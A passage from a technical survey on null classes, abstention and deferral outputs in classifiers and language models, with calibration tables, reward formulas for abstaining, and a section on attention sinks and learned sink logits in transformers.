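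Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested their method on ImageNet classifiers, with a nonlinear τ as the main version and a linear one for comparison. The table gives the ECE in percent for a ResNet-50, where u is the negative of the largest logit. In this ECE, "none" counts as a possible prediction, with p_0 as its confidence.

| Test images | Reject-or-classify | Nonlinear τ | Linear τ |
|---|---|---|---|
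| ImageNet | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 48.0 | 47.6 | 21.8 |
| Artistic renditions of known classes | 56.3 | 55.3 | 26.2 |
| NINCO, near-OOD | 40.3 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| SSB-hard, near-OOD | 51.8 | 49.4 | 43.4 |
| iNaturalist, far-OOD | 22.6 | 17.3 | 32.2 |
| Textures, far-OOD | 29.8 | 25.7 | 30.3 |

The nonlinear version improved every row, but only slightly on images of known classes. With other unfamiliarity scores, it sometimes did worse than reject-or-classify. For example, when u was the distance to the nearest validation images, the ECE on artistic renditions rose from 54.5% to 57.4%.

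The linear version did much better on known classes, including corrupted images of them, and much worse on some far-OOD sets. With ASH, a score computed after setting most of the features to zero, the linear version raised the error rate on iNaturalist from 15.9% to 50.3%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz take these results as evidence that τ should be nonlinear. That is reasonable if detecting obvious outliers matters most, but the linear version looks preferable for a system that mainly receives familiar or corrupted images.

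None of these tests measures calibration on mixed traffic, because each test set contains only known classes or only outliers. Suppose 100 inputs each have a null probability of 0.8, and 80 of them are outliers. The null probability is perfectly calibrated on the mixture. But on the 80 outliers "none" is always right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, and on the other 20 inputs it is always wrong, so the gap is 0.8. A low ECE on both kinds of set therefore requires near-perfect separation of outliers from known classes, as well as calibration. Pooling the sets in a realistic proportion before computing the ECE would measure calibration on mixed traffic.

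Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also note that their null logit lowers the class probabilities of accepted images. This can reduce the ECE of an overconfident classifier but may increase the ECE of a well-calibrated one, as in the example where 0.90 became 0.81.

### Calibration on ordinary test images

Two studies measured ECE on ordinary test images for networks with a trained null class. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) added a null class to Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. One of its methods, the Laplace approximation, finds these settings by fitting a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. Its outliers were ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

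Rashid and colleagues tested ordinary networks with a linear null class and with PreLoad, whose null logit grows with the squares of the features. The table gives the ECE in percent. The two Laplace columns come from Kristiadi and colleagues, and the other four come from Rashid and colleagues.

| Known classes | Laplace | Laplace, null class | Plain | Linear null class | PreLoad | PreLoad, fine-tuned |
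|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Clothing | 11.3 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| House numbers | 3.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

The null class had no consistent effect. It improved calibration on clothing and CIFAR-100 in both studies, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly reduced the Laplace network's ECE and raised the plain network's by almost half. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried a more elaborate Bayesian method that randomly samples the weights. Adding a null class raised this method's ECE from 1.7% to 6.2% on CIFAR-10, where it was already well calibrated, but lowered it from 4.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100.

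Two methods can also detect out-of-distribution inputs equally well but differ in calibration. On two text datasets, Laplace networks with a null class and Laplace networks trained with the outlier exposure loss both detected unknown texts with an FPR95 of 0%, but the ECE was 17.9% and 18.6% with the null class and 12.8% and 8.4% with outlier exposure.

Many of the image figures are surprisingly high. The plain MNIST network in the study by Rashid and colleagues had an accuracy of 99.5% and an ECE of 7.1%. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can add at most 0.5 points to the ECE of such a network. The other 6.6 points would have to come from underconfidence, which is unusual for a network trained this way. One possible explanation is that the calculation did not weight the bins by their size. It is therefore safer to use the figures to compare methods within each study than to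 compare them with ECE values in other papers.

### Why corrupted images leak into the null class

Kristiadi and colleagues found that the null class was generally their best method for detecting unknown images, but its ECE on corrupted images was higher than that of their other ways of training on outliers. They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They suggest that corrupted photographs of known classes may resemble the training outliers, so the null class can take some of their probability.

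Leakage is not always harmful, because plain classifiers tend to be overconfident on corrupted images. In an earlier example, fog reduced the accuracy to 50% while the temperature-scaled confidence stayed at 0.739. An average null probability of 0.32 would lower the confidence to 0.50, which happens to match the accuracy. A null probability of 0.60 would lower it to 0.30. The ECE would then be 0.20, almost as large as the original 0.24, but due to underconfidence instead of overconfidence.

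We should expect some leakage because of the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues trained on equal numbers of known images and outliers, so an ideal network would learn a prior probability of one half that an input is an outlier. CIFAR-10-C contains no outliers, so the class probabilities can be too low on this test even if they would be correct on an equal mixture of corrupted images and training outliers.

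Kristiadi and colleagues propose, but do not test, measuring calibration only on accepted inputs, meaning images with a low null probability. This would exclude many of the most heavily corrupted images, so the resulting ECE would not be comparable with that of a classifier that has to answer on every image.

The frequency correction gives another option. When a test set has no outliers, the new odds are zero, the corrected b falls without limit, and the probabilities become p_k / (1 − p_0), which is the plain softmax over the known classes. An ECE computed from these probabilities uses every image and is not affected by leakage. In the fog example, the confidence would return to 0.739, and the ECE would again reflect the classifier's overconfidence about which known class an image belongs to.

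### PreLoad on rotated and corrupted images

Rashid and colleagues argue that a carefully designed null class can be well calibrated under shift. They tested this on rotated MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10-C. On the digits, fine-tuned PreLoad did best overall and had the lowest ECE at rotations beyond 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE rose most with increasing corruption for the plain classifier, followed by the linear null class and energy fine-tuning. Outlier exposure did best, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Fine-tuned PreLoad came next, close to a variant of outlier exposure that generates harder outliers.

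The classifier with a linear null class was thus still better calibrated on corrupted images than one with no null class. Leakage made its calibration worse than that of the best alternatives but did not cancel the benefit of training on outliers.

It is less clear that PreLoad's design explains its advantage over the linear null class. The best version of PreLoad was fine-tuned from a trained classifier, while the linear null class was only trained from scratch. Rashid and colleagues observe that fine-tuned methods generally did better on CIFAR-10-C.

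The weight on the outlier loss, λ, also differed. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.02 in fine-tuning and 1 when PreLoad was trained from scratch. If each batch has equal numbers of known images and outliers, a λ of 0.02 is equivalent to training on one outlier for every 50 known images, or to lowering b by 3.9. A lower null logit would reduce leakage in any network with a null class, whether or not it uses squared features. A small λ cannot explain the result on rotated digits, where λ was 0.8. Fine-tuning a linear null class with the same values of λ would show how much of the advantage comes from PreLoad's design.

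Both studies of shifted images used small convolutional networks and date from 2021 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about how a null class would affect calibration in current large models.

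## An extra output trained to abstain or defer

A null class estimates the probability that an input belongs to none of the known classes, but this probability alone doesn't determine whether the system should answer. Suppose the known classes are cat and dog. If a photograph certainly shows one of them but is too blurred to tell which, the probability of "none" should be near zero, but it may still be better not to answer. If a sharp photograph shows a car, "none" is the correct answer and the system can give it with confidence.

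A network can use the same extra output as a null class or as an option to abstain, and only the training differs. "None" can be the correct label for a photograph of a car, but "abstain" is never a photograph's correct label, because whether to abstain depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong and how serious the error would be.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a system should abstain, as Ortiz (2026) recounts in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and c for abstaining. If the most likely class has probability q, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − q is greater than c, or when q is below 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely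 to be right.

This rule needs no extra output, but it needs calibrated confidence. The classifier in an earlier example had a confidence of 0.936 but an accuracy of 74%. With c = 0.2, it would answer, with an expected loss of 0.26. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 0.739, so it abstains, with a loss of 0.20.

Many systems have a limit on how often they may abstain rather than a known penalty for abstaining. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) shows that accuracy is then highest when the system abstains on the inputs with the lowest calibrated confidence. Other metrics can require a different choice. If only one patient in ten has a disease, a classifier with no information about a patient should output 0.1, so an output of 0.5 already reflects strong evidence of disease. Abstaining on the outputs nearest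 0.5, where confidence is lowest, may therefore be a poor way to improve the AUROC.

Ortiz tested a confidence threshold on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using the confidence that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash stated with each answer. The error rate was 23.6% when the system answered 98.7% of the questions, and 9.4% when a higher threshold reduced the share answered to 63.7%. When he gave the model 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18, its median confidence stayed at 0.9, which he takes as evidence that confidence does not track the available information. However, the same higher threshold worked better than the median suggests, keeping the error rate at about 9% because the system answered only 53.7% of the questions.

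### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, train an abstention output with a loss based on betting. A gambler divides some money among K horses and keeps back a share p_0. A bet on the winner pays o times the stake, so after the race the gambler has o p_y + p_0 times the original sum, where y is the winning horse. Maximising the average logarithm of this amount is equivalent to minimising

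loss = −ln(p_y + p_0 / o)

because the two differ only by the constant ln o. With p_0 = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

To see when complete abstention is best, start from p_0 = 1, where the quantity inside the logarithm is 1/o whichever class is correct. Now move a small amount ε from p_0 to class k, whose true probability is q_k. If class k is correct, the quantity grows by a fraction ε(o − 1). Otherwise it shrinks by a fraction ε. The average gain in the logarithm is

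ε (q_k (o − 1) − (1 − q_k)) = ε (o q_k − 1)

This is positive only if q_k exceeds 1/o. The loss is convex in the probabilities, so if no small move lowers it, no large one does. Complete abstention is therefore optimal exactly when no class has a probability above 1/o. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal network never abstains if o is above K and always abstains if o is below 1, so useful values of o lie between 1 and K.

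The cut-off 1/o corresponds to 1 − c in Chow's rule, but above it the ideal network still assigns some probability to abstaining. If o = 2 and the top class has a probability q above one half, the loss is lowest when p_0 = 2(1 − q) and the top class gets the rest.

| True probability of the top class | p_0 | Output for the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
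| 0.50 or less | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Here p_0 is twice the chance of error, not the probability that the input is an outlier. The probability of the top class is its output plus p_0/o, which in the second row is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80.

The cut-off for answering also depends on the decision rule. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a rule that accepts an input if o times the top class's output exceeds p_0. With o = 2, the ideal network then answers when q is above 2/3. Abstaining whenever p_0 is the largest output would raise the cut-off to 3/4. Liu and colleagues instead use validation data to choose a threshold for p_0, so that the classifier answers a desired share of inputs (its coverage).

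The next table gives the error rate in percent on the CIFAR-10 images that each classifier answered. SelectiveNet is an earlier method that trains a separate output for a chosen coverage.

| Coverage | Softmax confidence | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

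Deep Gamblers did best down to 80% coverage. Part of its lead existed at full coverage, and the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper. In the ideal case with o = 2, p_0 and top-class probability rank inputs in the same order, so the extra output adds no information. Liu and colleagues accept that one could compute the best p_0 from the class probabilities, and attribute the improvement to better features.

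Low values of o can make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with o below 6.3 from the start learned only to abstain. At first, a network can do little better than give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, but at o = 2.2 betting is worthwhile only above 0.45. Once p_0 is close to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is about −(o − 1)p_y, which is close to zero because p_y is small. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by training with cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data.

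They also report that the method rejects unknown inputs, but their test on artificial data is weak evidence. The two known classes were clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unknown cluster was around (5, −5). That point is equally far from both known clusters, so an ideal classifier would give the two classes equal probability there anyway. An unknown cluster around (5, 5) would have been a harder test.

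Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed the deep abstaining classifier in the same year, mainly for training data with wrong labels. Its loss is (1 − p_0)ℓ − α ln(1 − p_0), where p_0 is the probability of abstaining, ℓ is the cross-entropy over the known classes alone, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. For a fixed ℓ above α, the loss is lowest at p_0 = 1 − α/ℓ. With α = 1, an example with ℓ = 3 gets a p_0 of 0.67, so the network can abstain on a mislabelled photograph instead of memorising the wrong label.

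### Deferring to an expert

When a system abstains, a person often has to decide instead, and that person may be wrong too. In learning to defer, the training data include an expert's answer to each example as well as the correct label. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a softmax over K + 1 outputs with the loss

loss = −ln p_y − r ln p_0

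where r is 1 if the expert's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a given input, let a be the probability that the expert is right. The expected loss is

−(q_1 ln p_1 + … + q_K ln p_K) − a ln p_0

The weights q_1 to q_K and a add up to 1 + a. Dividing the expression by 1 + a turns it into an ordinary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the outputs match the weights:

p_k = q_k / (1 + a) and p_0 = a / (1 + a)

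p_0 is the largest output exactly when a exceeds every q_k, so the system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring has the same expected loss for every input.

Training the classifier and the deferral output together can help when the classifier is too simple to fit all the inputs. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of inputs, where the expert is always right on the larger group. A linear classifier trained alone on both groups would separate the classes in neither. If it is trained jointly with the deferral output, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

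Solving the formula for p_0 gives the expert's accuracy:

a = p_0 / (1 − p_0)

By the sigmoid identity from an earlier section, this ratio equals exp(b − L). With class logits (4, 1, 0) and b = 3.5, p_0 is 0.36 and the ratio is 0.57. If the extra output were a null class, p_0 would mean a 36% chance that the input is an outlier. In a system that defers, the ratio means that the expert has a 57% chance of being right.

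The formula gives an accuracy above 1 whenever p_0 exceeds one half. An ideal network never outputs such a p_0, because p_0 only reaches one half even when the expert is perfect, but the softmax allows it. The conversion also magnifies small errors. If p_0 should be 0.45 but is 0.48, the estimated accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.92.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these values at 1, the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy was 7.58%. In a related experiment with a more accurate expert, using p_0 itself as the estimate gave an ECE of 37%, compared with 3% for the ratio.

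Their fix replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate sigmoids. The last one is trained to predict whether the expert is right, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The system still defers when that output is the largest. In the first experiment, the change reduced the ECE from 7.58% to 3.01%, and the system's accuracy was as good or slightly better.

### A softmax that keeps the estimate below one

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the softmax is not to blame. They prove that the same problem arises with any loss of this general form that treats all K + 1 outputs alike. The class probabilities must sum to one, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Their asymmetric softmax therefore uses a plain softmax for the known classes and a different formula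 for the expert:

a = exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) − exp(z_max))

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials other than the largest sum to 3.72. With b = 3.5, the estimated probability that the expert is right is 33.12 / (33.12 + 3.72), or 0.90. The probability of cat, the top class, has the same form, 54.60 / (54.60 + 3.72), or 0.94. The expert's probability is therefore higher than the top class's exactly when b is above the largest logit, and it cannot exceed 1. The training loss is the sum of the usual cross-entropy for the class and a yes-or-no cross-entropy for whether the expert is right.

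The table compares the three methods, with all figures in percent. Error is measured for the whole system, coverage is the share of inputs the classifier keeps, and ECE is measured on the estimates of the expert's accuracy. The simulated CIFAR-100 expert is 75% accurate on 60 classes and guesses at random on the rest. The other two tasks use expert answers based on human annotations.

| Task | Method | Error | Coverage | ECE |
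|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary softmax | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-vs-all | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric softmax | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech | Ordinary softmax | 8.7 | 70.2 | 4.0 |
| Hate speech | One-vs-all | 9.6 | 77.2 | 1.7 |
| Hate speech | Asymmetric softmax | 8.1 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| Noisy ImageNet pictures | Ordinary softmax | 15.1 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
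| Noisy ImageNet pictures | One-vs-all | 14.2 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Noisy ImageNet pictures | Asymmetric softmax | 12.6 | 39.5 | 8.1 |

The asymmetric softmax had the lowest error here while sending the fewest inputs to the expert. With a better CIFAR-100 expert, who was right 94% of the time on the 60 classes, the ordinary softmax had a slightly lower error (18.7%, compared with 19.3% for the asymmetric softmax). But its classifier kept only 40% of the images, while the asymmetric softmax's kept 85%. When Cao and colleagues allowed at most 10% of images to go to this expert, the error was 59% with the ordinary softmax and 23% with the asymmetric one. So the ordinary softmax is a reasonable choice only if the expert has time to handle many of the inputs.

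Later work extended these losses to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that they lack realizable consistency. This means that even if some network of the chosen type could make every decision correctly, minimising the loss over networks of that type might not find one that does.

### A token for "I don't know"

A language model can express doubt through an additional token in its vocabulary. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add an [IDK] token and continue training on ordinary text. If the model's most likely token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to [IDK]:

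share moved = ½ × (1 − p_correct / p_max)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.2. The share of the target moved to [IDK] is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.6), or one third, which leaves two thirds for "France". The factor ½ ensures that [IDK] never gets a larger target than the correct token. When the model's top token is right, the target stays unchanged and the loss includes a penalty, −ln(1 − p_IDK), on any probability given to [IDK].

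Cohen and colleagues call the share an uncertainty factor, but it mainly measures how strongly the model preferred a wrong token. If "Germany" had a probability of 0.22 and "France" 0.21, the model would be very uncertain, yet the share would be only 0.02. The probability of [IDK] therefore does not estimate the chance of error.

They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 1 billion tokens and tested it on completing factual sentences. Precision is the percentage of given answers that are correct, and recall is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The two middle columns show results for the original model with different rules for abstaining. In one, the model abstains when the first token's probability is low. In the other, it samples several answers and abstains unless more than half agree in meaning.

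| Test | Original accuracy | Threshold: precision / recall | Agreement: precision / recall | [IDK]: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 70.1 / 38.9 | 71.1 / 40.6 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 88.5 / 65.5 |
| SQuAD facts | 45.8 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 72.5 / 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.6 / 20.6 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

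Precision rose on every test, but the effect on recall varied. On TriviaQA the model lost no correct answers overall, while on PopQA recall fell by 15 points, meaning the model lost about two fifths of the answers it used to get right. Sampling several answers worked almost as well on most tests without retraining, but it takes more computation for every question.

Training failed for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss very large. The [IDK] token is likely to appear somewhere in a long text, so Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested summaries.

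### Rewards for abstaining

Recent work trains abstention with reinforcement learning, usually by rewarding the words "I don't know" instead of adding a token. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns more than abstaining on average when

p > (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer)

Standard training gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the cut-off is zero and guessing never lowers the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, which raises the cut-off to one half. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses an adjustable penalty λ for a wrong answer, which makes the cut-off λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + λ).

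Stating the penalty in the prompt did not have this effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for each wrong answer. A penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Training with the penalty did change behaviour. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. The last two columns give the average score with 1 or 10 points deducted for each wrong answer.

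| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The model trained with λ = 1 nearly halved its errors while losing few correct answers. The best λ depends on how serious errors are in use, but a single model given λ in the prompt adapted only weakly to it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

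As with Deep Gamblers, training can get stuck in abstention. Many of these methods sample a group of answers to each question and reinforce those with an above-average reward. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which a model that is usually wrong early on learns to abstain. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, none is above average and learning stops. A model can sometimes recover. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point, but on only 10% later. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

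Other methods adjust the reward during training. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, change the weight on abstention according to the other answers in the group. They kept the original accuracy but beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for refusing to 1 − p, where p is the chance of a correct answer, estimated before this training begins. Answering has the higher expected reward when p is above one half, as with a fixed reward of 0.5, but the difference between answering and refusing is twice as large. However, the estimate can go out of date. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, refusing still earns 0.8. The method also adjusts the reward when a whole batch contains too many refusals, but this does not correct the estimate for a particular question.

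*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the full reward of 1 both for a correct answer and for expressing uncertainty. By the formula above, the cut-off is 1, so the reward never favours answering over expressing uncertainty. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered many questions, abstaining on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The proposed explanation is that training makes the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward, keeping the confident answers and replacing the doubtful ones.

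None of these rewards makes the probability of saying "I don't know" a calibrated estimate. The average reward is linear in that probability, so the best value is 0 on one side of the cut-off and 1 on the other. Trained models do not reach these extremes on every question, so Mohamadi and colleagues could ask again whenever a model abstained. On the logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of the model trained with λ = 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%.

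## The same constant inside attention layers

The term that leaves probability for "none of the known classes" also appears inside large language models, where it has a different job. These models are transformers, networks that keep a vector of features for every token and update it layer by layer. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from itself and the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The score s_j of token j measures how well its key matches the current token's query. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

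a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer then adds the result to the current token's features.

The attention weights always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. Scores of (4, 1, 0) and (−2, −5, −6) give the same weights, just as they gave the same class probabilities for the two photographs.

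### Miller's proposal

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + Σ_i exp(s_i))

If all n scores stay equal and fall without limit, the ordinary softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/n, while the weights in this version approach zero. This version is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros, so weight on that token adds nothing to the output. By the sigmoid identity from an earlier section, the head's output is the ordinary softmax output multiplied by sigmoid(L), where L is the log-sum-exp of the scores.

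The 1 in the denominator has less effect as the text gets longer. If a thousand tokens each have a score of −2, their weights still add up to 0.993. Each score would have to fall to −6.9 to bring the total down to one half.

Miller wanted to make language models easier to compress. A few of their activations, the numbers passed between layers, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which makes it hard to store them all with few bits. Researchers at Qualcomm had traced these outliers to the attention softmax and found more than 97% of them at spaces and punctuation marks. Miller predicted that adding 1 to the softmax denominator would remove the outliers, but he had not tested this and asked others to do so.

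### Attention sinks

Ordinary transformers can get a similar effect without the constant. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues reported that many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and called this an attention sink. The model also learns to make the first token's value vector very small. If that vector is close to zero and gets 90% of the weight, the head contributes only about a tenth of what it otherwise would. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it, and it carries little information since it can attend only to itself. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that setting the first token's value vector to exactly zero barely affected performance.

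The first token's score therefore acts as a null logit. Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves less room to distinguish the remaining tokens, because queries must stay close to the first token's key and other keys must stay away from it.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested Miller's change on models with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs. It reports that the first token received up to 64.8% of the attention in the ordinary models but only 1% to 3% in the modified ones, and that adding 1 to the denominator was enough to remove the first token's dominance. The extreme activations also shrank, but they shrank most when the researchers changed the optimiser as well. Miller's prediction was therefore only partly right, because the attention softmax was not the only cause of the extreme activations. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, stayed the same or fell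 slightly.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force softmax attention to form a sink. In the task it studies, each sequence has a start token without content, one trigger token, and ordinary tokens with random content. The network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Some real heads behave similarly. One head in the language model Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

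The theorem for one layer considers the largest error over all sequences and positions. As this error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The argument has three steps:

1. Away from the trigger, the output must be close to zero. If an ordinary token often gets substantial weight there, many ordinary tokens must have value vectors close to zero.
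2. At the trigger, the output must change when the content of an earlier token changes.
3. Tokens with value vectors close to zero cannot produce that change. The weight away from the trigger must therefore go to the start token.

With several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position, but not every head needs one.

ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink. It replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to add up to 1, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. In experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax networks put nearly all their attention weight on the start token at positions other than the trigger, while ReLU networks put almost none there and were about as accurate.

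The proof also covers other attention rules if the weights always add up to at least a fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. Miller's formula breaks the first condition because its total weight can approach zero, and it can solve this task without a sink. Suppose every token except the start token has a score of 10 at the trigger, and all other scores are −10. The total weight away from the trigger is then at most 0.0007, while at the trigger, the tokens to be averaged get almost exactly equal weights.

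The theorem shows that a sink can be necessary, but the task is artificial, and sinks in real models may have other causes too.

### A learned constant for each head

The two gpt-oss language models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, use a trainable version of Miller's constant. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned term in its softmax denominator, which lets the head give no attention to any token. This term is exp(b), where b is the head's sink logit, and it replaces the 1 in Miller's version.

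The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers with 64 heads each, so only 1,536 of its 21 billion parameters are these numbers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that another language model, MiMo-V2-Flash, has the same term.

The sink logit differs between heads but is the same for every input. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that this limits how well a head can adapt to its context. An ordinary sink is more flexible because the first token's score depends on the current token's query. With a fixed b, the head's total weight can still vary, but only through the scores of the real tokens.

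### Experiments on abstention and filtering

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) tested what the sink logit contributes by training language models with about 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters on educational web pages. To compare different kinds of attention, he trained three models of each kind at each size. Models that shared a random seed saw the same text in the same order, which made small differences easier to detect.

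At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6.0% of its attention weight on the first token, whose value vector was 42% as long as a typical one. With a sink logit, the first token got 0.5% of the weight on real tokens, and its value vector had a normal length. The sink logit's term in the denominator took 31% of all the weight.

Wang also measured gpt-oss-20b on blocks of 1,024 tokens from Wikipedia. The added term took 34% of the weight in the 12 layers that can attend to all earlier tokens, and 48% in the 12 layers that are limited to a window of 128 tokens. The first token got 6.4% of the remaining weight in the full-attention layers and 0.3% in the windowed layers.

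The figure of 0.3% is weak evidence that the sink logit removed the sinks, because seven eighths of the positions in a block are too far from the first token to attend to it through a window of 128. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests the same reason why sinks in this model rise and fall between alternate layers. In six of the layers without a window, the first token still got 9% to 17% of the weight. Wang does not count these as ordinary sinks, because the first token's value vector was at least as long as a typical one, so the heads were using its content. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a sink logit.

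The next table shows how much each change lowered the cross-entropy on new text. The gate is a separate mechanism that acts on the value vectors.

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | Sink logit | Gate | Both | Weight on added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.212 | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 | 12% |
| 50 million | 3.540 | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 | 27% |
| 124 million | 3.371 | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 | 31% |
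| 350 million | 3.029 | 0.0103 | not trained | 0.0193 | 53% |

The sink logit's benefit was small. At 124 million parameters, it lowered perplexity by about 0.5%. At 350 million, the improvements in the three pairs of models varied so much (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026) that their average is an unreliable estimate of the true effect. From 10 to 124 million parameters, the benefit shrank even though the added term took more of the attention weight. Wang suggests that larger ordinary models gain less from a separate term because they develop better sinks themselves.

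Learning the constant may not matter much. In the smallest models, Miller's fixed constant of 1 lowered the loss by 0.0160, close to the 0.0185 from a learned sink logit. An extra token with a learned value vector lowered it by only 0.0025, which is within the random variation between runs. Unlike the constant, such a token still adds something to the output when it receives weight.

### What a gate adds

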